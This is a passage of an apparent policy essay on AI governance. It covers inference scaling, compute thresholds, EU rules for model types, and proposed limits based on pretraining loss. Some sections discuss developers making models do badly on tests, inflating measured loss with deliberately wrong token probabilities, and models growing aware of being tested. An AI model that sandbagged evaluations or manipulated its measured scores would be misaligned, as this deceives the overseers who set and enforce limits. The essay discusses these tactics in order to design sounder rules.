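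The benefit of extra inference compute depends on the task, so it can't be counted the way warheads were. A model with 100 times the inference compute may be far better at mathematics and no better at translation. A Minuteman III with three warheads had three whatever the target was, so a treaty could assign it a single number.

### A cost on every use

Inference costs money every time someone uses a model, unlike training, which is a one-time cost. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that scores tend to rise with the logarithm of compute, so each further gain of the same size multiplies the cost. In its most expensive configuration, o3 cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3.

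At first, this expense limits how widely anyone can use the extra ability. If a model needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can work on only 1 percent as many tasks at once. This limit offers only temporary protection, because Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

The amount of compute that inference requires also gives little protection when one success is enough, such as finding a flaw in a widely used program. The 100-billion-parameter model from the first section could write 30 trillion tokens on a single problem before its inference compute matched its training compute.

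### Ord's argument and his lower threshold

Ord drew out the consequences for regulation soon after the first reasoning models appeared. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that amounts to

equivalent training compute = C × m^0.7

where C is the training compute and m is the multiple of the usual inference. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the inference, the result is

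10²⁴ × (10⁴)^0.7 ≈ 6 × 10²⁶.

Training this model took a hundredth of the compute in California's threshold, but it would perform like a model trained with well above that amount. Ord warns against relying too much on such formulas, because the benefit depends on the task.

Ord's argument depends on where the extra inference happens. If it happens during deployment, when customers use the model, training thresholds no longer separate dangerous systems from safe ones. Regulators could try to count deployment compute too, but they would then be regulating uses of a model instead of the model itself, which he considers harder.

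Developers can also use inference inside training. They let a model reason at length, keep its best work, train a new model to produce the same results directly, and then repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way for 40 days. The program reached a rating of 5,185 using search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Its trained network reached 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional. Ord thinks language models might improve in the same way, but says it is not at all clear that this would work.

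The EU counts this kind of compute because its total includes synthetic data generation. California's definition does not mention data generation. Ord worries more about secrecy, since a company could improve its best model many times over without releasing it. He wrote that crossing the EU's threshold brings oversight only once a company deploys the model in Europe. That probably understates the law, which requires companies to give notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold. Ansari also cites a legal analysis that found the AI Act applies to most internal use. Even so, the public would not learn what the model can do from either the notice or the Act's coverage of internal use.

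Ord suggests saving training thresholds by adding a lower one. The usual 10²⁶ would apply to every model, and perhaps 10²⁴ would apply to models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. START I similarly counted bombers by whether they were equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, regardless of what they were carrying that day. The advantage of both rules is that nobody has to monitor daily use.

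By Ord's formula, setting the lower threshold 100 times below the higher one corresponds to about 720 times the usual inference (720^0.7 ≈ 100). If regulators assumed only 100 times the usual inference, the lower threshold would be about 4 × 10²⁴.

Almost every leading model now reasons at length, so the lower threshold would soon be the only one that mattered. At $2 an hour for an H100, 10²⁴ operations cost about $1.4 million, which many startups can afford. Covering those startups might be acceptable in a disclosure law with a revenue test like California's, but much less so in a law that imposes heavy duties. Ord also concedes that his proposed fix adds complexity and leaves fewer bright lines. Someone would have to decide how much reasoning training puts a model in the stricter group.

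### Four ways under a threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos list inference as one of four techniques that can keep a capable model below a training compute threshold. They wrote about the EU's law and the Biden administration's executive order, which the government has since revoked.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model | A detectable general improvement from about 15 percent more compute | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training |
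| Reusing a model, for example by training a smaller one on its answers | Up to 10 times less compute | Cover the new model if its teacher was over the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Expanding a trained model with new, untrained parameters | 20 to 76 percent less compute | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth for such models |
| Using more inference | About 100 times less training compute | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it |

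The fine-tuning exemption has held up worst of the remedies. Its 15 percent threshold comes from a pretraining formula in which 14.4 percent more compute improves a model's predictions by 2 percent, but reinforcement learning does not follow that formula. Ord estimates that the training that made the first reasoning models used roughly 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, so the exemption would have left out some of the most valuable training anyone had done. The EU and the American states count all later training, which works better.

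The proposal to cover a model whose teacher was over the threshold is stronger because it deals with distilled models, which New York's amended law no longer covers. However, a regulator would need to know which model was the teacher, and the developer might never have released it.

The inference remedy is the hardest to apply. In an example that Pistillo and Villalobos describe as purely illustrative, a developer takes a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and raises its inference from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ operations. (They call this three orders of magnitude, but it is four.) They treat the increase as equivalent to 100 times the training compute, which brings the model to 10²⁶ and puts it over the EU's threshold. Since the exchange rate varies by task, the same model could be above the threshold when it writes code and below it when it translates a letter. They expect enforcement to be difficult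 in mathematics and coding, because hundreds of models could benefit from more inference.

### No duties on inference

In September 2026, Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging, non-statutory code. All three attach obligations to training compute but none to inference. The three American state laws set no threshold for inference either.

Ansari then rated twenty ways in which governments or companies could monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen use technology that major providers already sell. Providers record the tokens in each request for billing, often listing reasoning tokens separately. They also identify account holders and cap how fast each customer can send requests. A national regulator could therefore ask for records that already exist. Measuring the electricity each request uses remains speculative, and cryptographic proof that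 a particular computation produced a particular answer still needs years of research.

These tools depend on a cooperative provider. Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, which is the case a treaty between rivals would have to address. Providers also can't meter use by anyone who downloads a model and runs it on their own machines. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add rules on inference.

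### What would an inference limit count?

A limit on operations per task would most closely track the computation that improves a single answer, but it would require someone to decide where a task begins and ends. Suppose the limit is 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 100,000 tokens from the 100-billion-parameter model. Fifty agents working together could use 10¹⁸ operations in total without any one of them exceeding the limit. The American rule on rented chips counts "linked" data centers together, and an inference limit would need a similar rule for linked requests.

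A per-task limit would also penalize long jobs. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a post on the Alignment Forum, separates using more compute on the same task from taking on a larger one. A model that does a month of programming will use far more tokens than one that fixes a single bug, even if it uses no more per hour of work. Regulators could scale the limit to the time a person would need, but they would have to estimate that time for every kind of job.

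Operations per user are easier to record, because providers already meter accounts. A limit of 10²⁰ operations a day would allow about 500 million tokens from the same model. These could go to half a million short answers or one very long task, so the limit is a poor guide to the most capable use. Users can also open several accounts, and a large company may have thousands of employees. A limit written for customers might not cover the developer's own researchers, who may be the heaviest users.

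Total operations are the easiest quantity for another country to check, because inspectors can start from the number of chips and the hours they run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing in chip-hours, separating inference for customers from inference for their own use. A limit on total operations controls how much work AI does overall, but it hardly restricts any single task. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day. One thousandth of that would let the 100-billion-parameter model write about 17 billion tokens on one problem.

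The choice of limit therefore depends on the danger. A government worried about a single breakthrough that takes a lot of compute, such as a new weapon design, would need a per-task limit, which is the hardest kind to define and check. If it worried more about AI systems doing research around the clock, a limit on total compute would work better.

Any of these limits would also loosen as models used inference more efficiently. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of them. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. The cost fell by only a factor of three, because each token from the newer model was more expensive. A limit counted in tokens would have lost most of its effect within eight months, and a limit counted in operations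 would probably have lost less.

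## Could a limit attach to a type of model?

SALT II counted a missile as MIRVed if any missile of its type had flown with several warheads, so nobody had to check how many warheads each missile carried. A similar rule for AI would group related models into types and treat every model in a type as having the highest ability that any of them had shown in testing. If testers gave the models tools and plenty of time to reason, the rule would capture much of the ability that a training compute threshold misses.

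None of the AI laws and proposals described so far contains a complete rule of this kind, but some European Union documents contain parts of one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover when a changed model is still the same model, and when someone who changes a model becomes its "provider", the party responsible for it under the AI Act. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, adds standards for testing.

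| Clause | What exists | What is hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Membership: which models form a type | The EU treats a developer's later work on a model as the same model | Including models that outsiders modify or distill |
| Attribution: what number each member gets | EU testing standards, and a presumption that a heavily modified top model is still a top model | Counting every member at the best result of any member |
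| Lowering: how a number can fall | Safeguards do not take a model out of the EU's top category | A limited credit for weights kept under guard |
| New type: when membership ends | The EU's one-third rule for outsiders, and a fixed line in California's vetoed SB 1047 | One test for developers and outsiders alike |

The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these duties.

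### What makes two models one type?

A type could be all models with shared weights, the parameter values set by training. Anyone who trained the same pretrained model further, compressed it or merged it with another would produce a new member. Alternatively, a type could be everything that one developer builds from one pretraining run. The broadest definition, common descent, also includes small models that anyone trains on a member's answers.

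The Commission's approach is closest to the definition by developer. In its view, a model's life cycle begins with the large pretraining run, and everything later developed from that run by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, is part of the same model. The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques like distillation, merging and quantization (storing the parameters as shorter numbers) make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier draft, stresses that the original provider's later work is "never a new model".

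A developer could therefore pretrain a model with 10²⁵ operations, use ten times as many on reinforcement learning, and the result would still count as the same model. That does little harm under the EU's rules, because the developer has to keep assessing the model's risks throughout its life cycle. It would matter more in a treaty that assigned each type a number once and never updated it.

Distilled models are the hardest to classify. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) classes a distilled model as a "completely new, independent model artifact" and a compressed one as a modified version of the original. Calling the distilled model independent is accurate in engineering terms, since it starts with its own weights, but much of its ability comes from the teacher model.

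The Commission requires developers to count the compute that a teacher model used to write private training text, even for answers they threw away, but not the compute used to train the teacher. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting teacher models, and warns more generally that leaving out parts of the development process lets developers game the total.

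A regulator could also look at a model's behavior instead of its ancestry. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose comparing a modified model with the original, either by their abilities across many tests or by their answers to individual questions. They also suggest proxies, such as the compute and data used to make the change. When the European Commission (2025) published the study, it said the work had informed its guidelines. The Commission chose compute, which is easier to check but a weaker indicator of what has changed.

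### The one-third rule

An outsider who modifies a model becomes a provider, under the guidelines, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". For an original trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the line is

(6 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

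The new provider's duties cover only the modification. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk category, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too, and the new provider has to notify the Commission.

The European Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more operations, and it wanted to treat large and small models equally. It acknowledges that few modifications cross the threshold today. Its *General FAQ* presents this as an advantage, because most companies can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties.

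A third of the original compute is a lot for a modification. The reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 probably added less than 20 percent, by Epoch AI's estimate, so it would have stayed well under the threshold if someone other than OpenAI had done it. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that lawyers have seen fine-tuned models whose capabilities had changed materially with far less than a third of the original compute. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort modifications by technique instead. They treat reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as substantial, and system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial.

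A fixed threshold would avoid one of these problems. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. For an original trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is about the same as the EU's threshold of one third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 10²⁷, the EU's threshold rises to 3.3 × 10²⁶. An outsider could then improve the model using three times as much compute as California's threshold for a frontier model and still not reach the EU's.

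The EU's line is also less precise than it looks. There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, and most estimates include only the final pretraining run. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent. If the original model's reported total is 6 × 10²⁵, a third of the true total could be anywhere from 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.6 × 10²⁵.

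If the original model is in the systemic-risk category and a modifier cannot know or estimate its total, the modifier has to use a third of the EU's general threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In this example, that is a sixth of the threshold an informed modifier would face. Developers who keep their totals secret can therefore make the rule stricter for everyone who builds on their models.

Successive changes also pose a problem. Suppose one company adds 30 percent to a model and publishes the result, and another company adds 30 percent to that. If each compares its work with the model it started from, neither crosses the line, although the total has grown by 69 percent (1.3² = 1.69). SALT II prevented this by measuring every improved missile against the missiles of May 1979. An AI treaty could similarly measure all later training against the type's original pretraining run.

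### Counting every member at the best result

The central clause would treat each member as having the highest ability that any member had shown. "Shown" needs a definition, because a model's score depends on the test conditions, and the code of practice is a good starting point. Companies that sign it must test a model with skill and resources that match those of the people who might misuse it, for instance by adjusting tools, inference and fine-tuning. They must also give their testers the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

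Some developers already test with extra inference. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists hacking tests with flexible token limits, and some tests on biological and other weapons with results that count a success in any of five attempts. The number of attempts can matter more than the model. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten has a 41 percent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, and a 99 percent chance in 50.

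A treaty would have to specify the testing budget. If it set a sum of money per task, testers could afford more reasoning as inference got cheaper, so an old model's score might rise even though nobody had changed the model. That seems right for a limit on dangerous abilities, since an attacker could afford more reasoning too.

Taking the best result also overstates capability. If 50 members are equally capable and luck shifts each test score by a standard deviation of about 3 points, the best of the 50 scores will typically be about 7 points too high. Requiring a second, independent test before a record counts corrects for this.

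A type would also need a separate number for each kind of danger. If one member is good at biology and poor at hacking, and another is the reverse, the type would count as good at both, although no single member is. This is less unfair than it sounds when the members share base weights, because anyone who has the base could probably make either version.

The existing EU rules contain a weaker form of this inheritance, since they presume that a heavily modified top model is still a top model. The code also has a form that favors the developer, who can skip parts of the process for a new model if it does no better on the relevant benchmarks than a "safe reference model" and the developer knows of no other reason for concern. The reference model has usually been through a full risk assessment. If it loses its status as a safe reference model, the developer has six months to find another or complete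 the skipped parts.

### Four models, three definitions

Suppose Company A pretrains a base model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes the weights. It then trains a reasoning version, which it keeps private, and uses that version's answers to train a small model from scratch. Company B downloads the base model and spends 3 × 10²⁴ operations training it to break into computers. A treaty requires strict security for any model that is counted as scoring 75 or more on a test of 100 hacking tasks. All the scores are invented.

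| Model | Its own best score | Shared weights | One developer | Common descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's base model | 25 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| A's reasoning version | 70 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| A's distilled small model | 45 | 45 | 70 | 80 |
| B's fine-tune | 80 | 80 | 80, as a type of its own | 80 |
| Models at 75 or more | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Grouping by developer gives the worst result here. The base model counts at 70, below the line, although B has shown that anyone can get it to 80. B's training cost about $4 million, at $2 an hour for an H100. B would probably not be a provider under the EU's guidelines, because it used only 5 percent of the original compute.

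Common descent has the opposite fault. The small model counts at 80 because of something B did to the base model, even though the small model contains neither the base model's weights nor anything B added.

Shared weights is the best of the three definitions because it is based on what someone who has the weights could make the model do with little effort. But it excludes the small model from the family too easily, since a distilled model may have learned more from its teacher than its developer admits. A reasonable compromise is to start a distilled model at its teacher's number and lower it once outside testers have measured the model. The small model would then count at 80 until they confirmed the 45.

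### Could a type's number come down?

The nearest AI equivalent to downloading a missile is adding safeguards, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with hacking. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the systemic-risk category, because the model still poses the risk and the provider still has to manage it. Likewise, a type rule should not reclassify a model because of its safeguards. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals with further training, and testers already measure the version with the fewest safeguards.

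A developer might instead train the model to lose the ability itself. Even if that worked, the earlier weights would still exist, and the developer could reload them in minutes, whereas putting warheads back on missiles takes months. The code of practice has companies keep a secure internal register of every device that stores their unreleased weights. The register helps guard against theft, but a rival government would have to trust the company to keep it accurately, and no inspector can prove that a copy doesn't exist.

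The number assigned to a type should fall only to correct a faulty test if its weights have been published. If the weights have stayed under guard, the parties could allow a small, capped credit, as START I did with its cap of 1,250 warheads, but the credit probably wouldn't be worth the inspections it would require.

The EU does let models leave its top category, though for a different reason. A provider with "objective, detailed and new reasons" can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months. The category is for models that match the most advanced ones, so the Commission expects the standard for inclusion to rise over time. A model can therefore apparently leave merely because others have overtaken it, which a treaty aimed at a fixed danger could not allow.

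### Splitting and merging families

If types are defined by shared weights, a new type begins when somebody pretrains a model from scratch. Whether developers would want a type to cover many models or few depends on the rules the treaty applies to each type.

If a limit capped the number of types, as SALT II allowed each side one new type of ICBM, developers would keep all their models in one family and go on training the same base model for years. The Commission's idea of a life cycle would let them do so indefinitely. If every model in a family instead counted at the best model's score, developers would want to split off their weaker commercial models. They could do so by distilling them into fresh weights, which costs about $3 million for a model that takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations. This is another reason to start a distilled model's count at the teacher's number.

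Companies might also arrange for someone else to make a change. The Commission has partly covered this by treating work done on the provider's behalf as the provider's own. When it isn't obvious who modified a model, as when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's servers, the Commission may look at who controls the weights. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company might get around a related rule for high-risk AI systems by steering a model with specially tuned prompts instead of fine-tuning it. The company could get the same effect and argue that it has made no substantial modification. This would not help the company under a type rule, because a result achieved through prompting counts for everyone who has the same weights.

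When two models are merged, the Commission adds up the compute used to produce all the weights that went into the merger. Under a type rule, the merged model would take the higher of the two original models' numbers.

A harder question is how much a model must have learned from another before it counts as distilled. The public internet is full of AI-written text, which the Commission leaves out of its compute count because developers may not be able to tell it from human writing. If training on any amount of this text made a model the same type as the model that wrote it, nearly all new models would soon belong to one type. The rule would have to cover only deliberate training on the answers of an identifiable teacher model, above some agreed share of the training data.

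Regulators of other products instead treat a changed product as new if its maker did not plan the change. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that retraining a high-risk AI system under the EU's Act is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration can likewise approve a plan for future changes together with a medical device. Changes that follow the plan and meet its acceptance criteria need no new application. An AI treaty could borrow the acceptance criteria. Developers would declare how far they expect a type's scores to rise, and if any model of that type exceeded the forecast, the whole type would be tested again.

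### Small models, hidden tests and open weights

Counting small derivatives at their family's best score could be a heavy burden. Companies sell compact models for phones and call centers, and many of these could not plan a cyberattack however long they reasoned. Under SALT II's type rule, an owner gained nothing by putting fewer warheads on a missile. Similarly, a developer has no reason to keep a small model weak if it counts at 80 regardless. A right to a separate test would solve most of these problems for distilled models. Compressed copies should keep the family's score unless testers with a generous budget find that a little retraining doesn't restore the lost ability.

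A more serious objection is that developers would stop looking for dangerous abilities. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that if dangerous properties trigger regulation, companies have a "quite perverse" incentive not to investigate or disclose them. An AI company can test a model in its own building without anyone noticing, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union could watch each other's missile tests from ships and satellites.

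The parties could reverse this incentive with a high default. If an untested type counted at 90, a developer that wanted 70 would have to let testers establish that number. Similarly, the Commission puts the burden of proof on a provider that claims its model is less capable even though it is above the compute threshold. START I's 40 percent rule likewise kept a country from getting a low number through convenient tests. But a high default would give companies a reason to make their models do badly on the tests, so the testers would have to come from outside and be able to fine-tune the model. The code already calls for outside evaluators in most cases, but it excuses companies that can't find qualified ones.

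AI models also lack features like those that let a satellite tell one bomber from another. A digital fingerprint can confirm that two files are identical, but changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint. An inspector who has the weights of two models can often tell whether one came from the other, since fine-tuning usually changes most parameters only slightly. Distillation leaves no such trace in the weights, so the inspector would need the training records. A type rule between rival governments would therefore require access to company files that neither SALT II nor START required for missiles. Without that access, whether a model counted as part of a type would depend on what its developer chose to declare.

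Open weights are a problem for a different reason. Once A has published its base model, it can't recall the copies or stop B from training a dangerous version. If B's score of 80 imposed new duties on A, A would be responsible for a file that it no longer controls and thousands of people already have, and the duties would protect nobody. It would be better for testers to fine-tune the model themselves before publication, with about the budget a capable outsider might have. Their result would become the type's score. Later results from outsiders would still raise that score, but the new duties would fall on companies that host or improve the model and on members of the type whose weights are still private. The developer couldn't hide a high score for long, because anyone can test a published model.

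### Duties on the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a law could instead count only compute spending or combine several tests. A covered developer's duties would apply to its activities as a whole, including how it guards its secrets, vets its staff and uses models internally.

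They compare this with how American law treats medicines and banks. Regulators approve each drug because it changes little once it is on the market. With banks, regulators supervise the institution, because a failure in its procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. AI models change quickly and depend on the systems around them, which makes them more like financial products than drugs.

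A rule for companies also covers cases that no rule for counting models can. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A company might also combine a powerful agent that knows nothing about biological weapons with a weaker model that knows about them. Or it might use a covered model to invent a better design, then train a successor with too little compute to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether such a successor should count because a covered model helped design it, and what to do if people had helped too. If the company is above the spending line, it is covered in all these cases without anyone having to settle those questions.

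For duties such as reporting, audits and security, a rule based on company spending is better than a type rule. Company spending is easier to define than a family of models, and a company gains nothing under the rule by not testing. The company-size tests in California's law and Anthropic's federal proposal already partly follow this approach.

The approach is weaker when the limit is on what anyone may possess or release. B made the most dangerous model in the example for about $4 million and would be exempt. Thieves who stole A's reasoning version would also be exempt, although police and intelligence agencies would have to deal with theft under any rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose their scheme as the only form of AI regulation, and they wrote it for American law, where a regulator can demand a company's accounts. Rival governments would find a spending test hard to verify, because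 a state laboratory can hide its budget in a ministry's, and wages and chip prices differ between countries. A treaty would also have to specify what the covered companies may not do, which would require some way to tell which models are too capable.

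## Could the limit be set in pretraining loss or a capability score?

Pretraining loss and capability scores measure the model itself rather than the compute used to train it. A limit set in either unit would therefore remain effective if better algorithms got more out of each operation. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on loss. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with figures showing that such a limit could stop a weaker model before a stronger one.

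### What the number means

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester looks up the probability the model gave to each correct next token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages the results. If a model gave 0.25 to "really", 0.5 to "like" and 0.8 to "chocolate", its loss would be

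(1.386 + 0.693 + 0.223) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15. The model's uncertainty was roughly that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

The average depends on the number of tokens, and each company has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a second model assigns the same words the same total probability, but its tokenizer cuts them into five tokens. Its loss is 2.302 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.46, which makes it look like a much better predictor even though it isn't. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both models the same loss, 2.302 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.105.

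In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, David Manheim, posting as Davidmanheim (2026), pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A naive limit per token would therefore put Anthropic's models closer to the limit. Boaz Barak and others quickly replied that adjusting for this was easy and that nobody had made a specific proposal yet. Manheim's complaint was that a good-faith proposal shouldn't leave rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

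The loss figure also depends on the test text. OpenAI uses unseen material from its own codebase, according to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), published by the evaluation group METR. Anthropic measures loss on its own data. Its first Claude model, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313, while OpenAI's best unreleased model of November 2026 had 0.732. If the units were the same, Anthropic's first model would have beaten every model OpenAI has built. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, as Kaplan notes in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

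Measuring loss per character on a shared test text would fix most of this. Inspectors would need fresh, unpublished writing for each test, since a developer could train on anything public. The choice of text may matter less than expected. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested open models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text from after their training data ended, and the main result hardly changed between them.

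### Pachocki's common limits

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) bases the case for loss on the idea that AI developers are mostly harnessing one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Better prediction has brought new abilities that nobody designed individually. OpenAI published its own losses to support the argument. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and adds the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each loss implies for the correct token.

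| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| Pachocki's window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

GPT-3.5 and a model that produces groundbreaking mathematics are ten percentage points apart in the right-hand column. By Pachocki's account, groundbreaking mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76. Small differences in loss can evidently matter a great deal, so a limit would need precise measurement. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen text is small. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

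Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking a model's behavior to get worse, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested. He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

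There may not be much time to agree on a first limit. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Starting from 0.732 in November, the faster rate reaches 0.70 in

(0.732 − 0.70) ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.2 years,

or two and a half months, and 0.68 in four. The slower rate would take nearly a year and a half just to reach 0.70. The faster line covers less than a year of models, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

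Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be set (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". But their post still named no first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

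Loss has several advantages as a unit. It sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins. Most importantly, it reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a compute threshold misses, so a loss limit would still constrain a developer that advanced through better algorithms instead of more compute. Kaplan thinks a developer with no restrictions on its research could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations on one training run.

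But nobody can say in advance what a model with a given loss will be able to do. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A limit of 0.70 would be a guess about where the danger starts, much like a limit of 10²⁶ operations.

### Four models that loss puts in the wrong order

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, published Anthropic's own curve in return, and argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number:

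| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had losses of about 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

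Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model that predicts text very well will be good at many things, but enough further training may make a model with mediocre loss good at them too. A limit needs the upper bound. START I could attribute ten warheads to each SS-18 because it also banned loading more than ten. A loss limit alone places no such restriction on what developers add after pretraining.

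How much progress would continue under a loss limit? Ivanov estimated this from 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using a formula that predicts a model's score from its loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best open models overall:

6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52 percent.

On these figures, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent of the speed remaining. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a cap leaves post-training and inference as the only ways to improve. The sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the step from GPT-4o to o1, the largest jump in Kaplan's table. A loss limit wouldn't restrict another invention of that kind at all.

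### How to make a good model look bad

Developers normally want a low loss, but a limit would give them a reason to raise a model's measured loss without making it less capable, and this may be easy. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to every word that contains one, so its loss is infinite if the test includes such a word. The model could still be extremely capable.

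A milder version works too. Take a model with a loss of 0.68 on a test of 1,000 tokens, and suppose its developer trains it to give one of those tokens a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The negative logarithm of 10⁻³⁰ is about 69, so the average becomes

(999 × 0.68 + 69) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.75.

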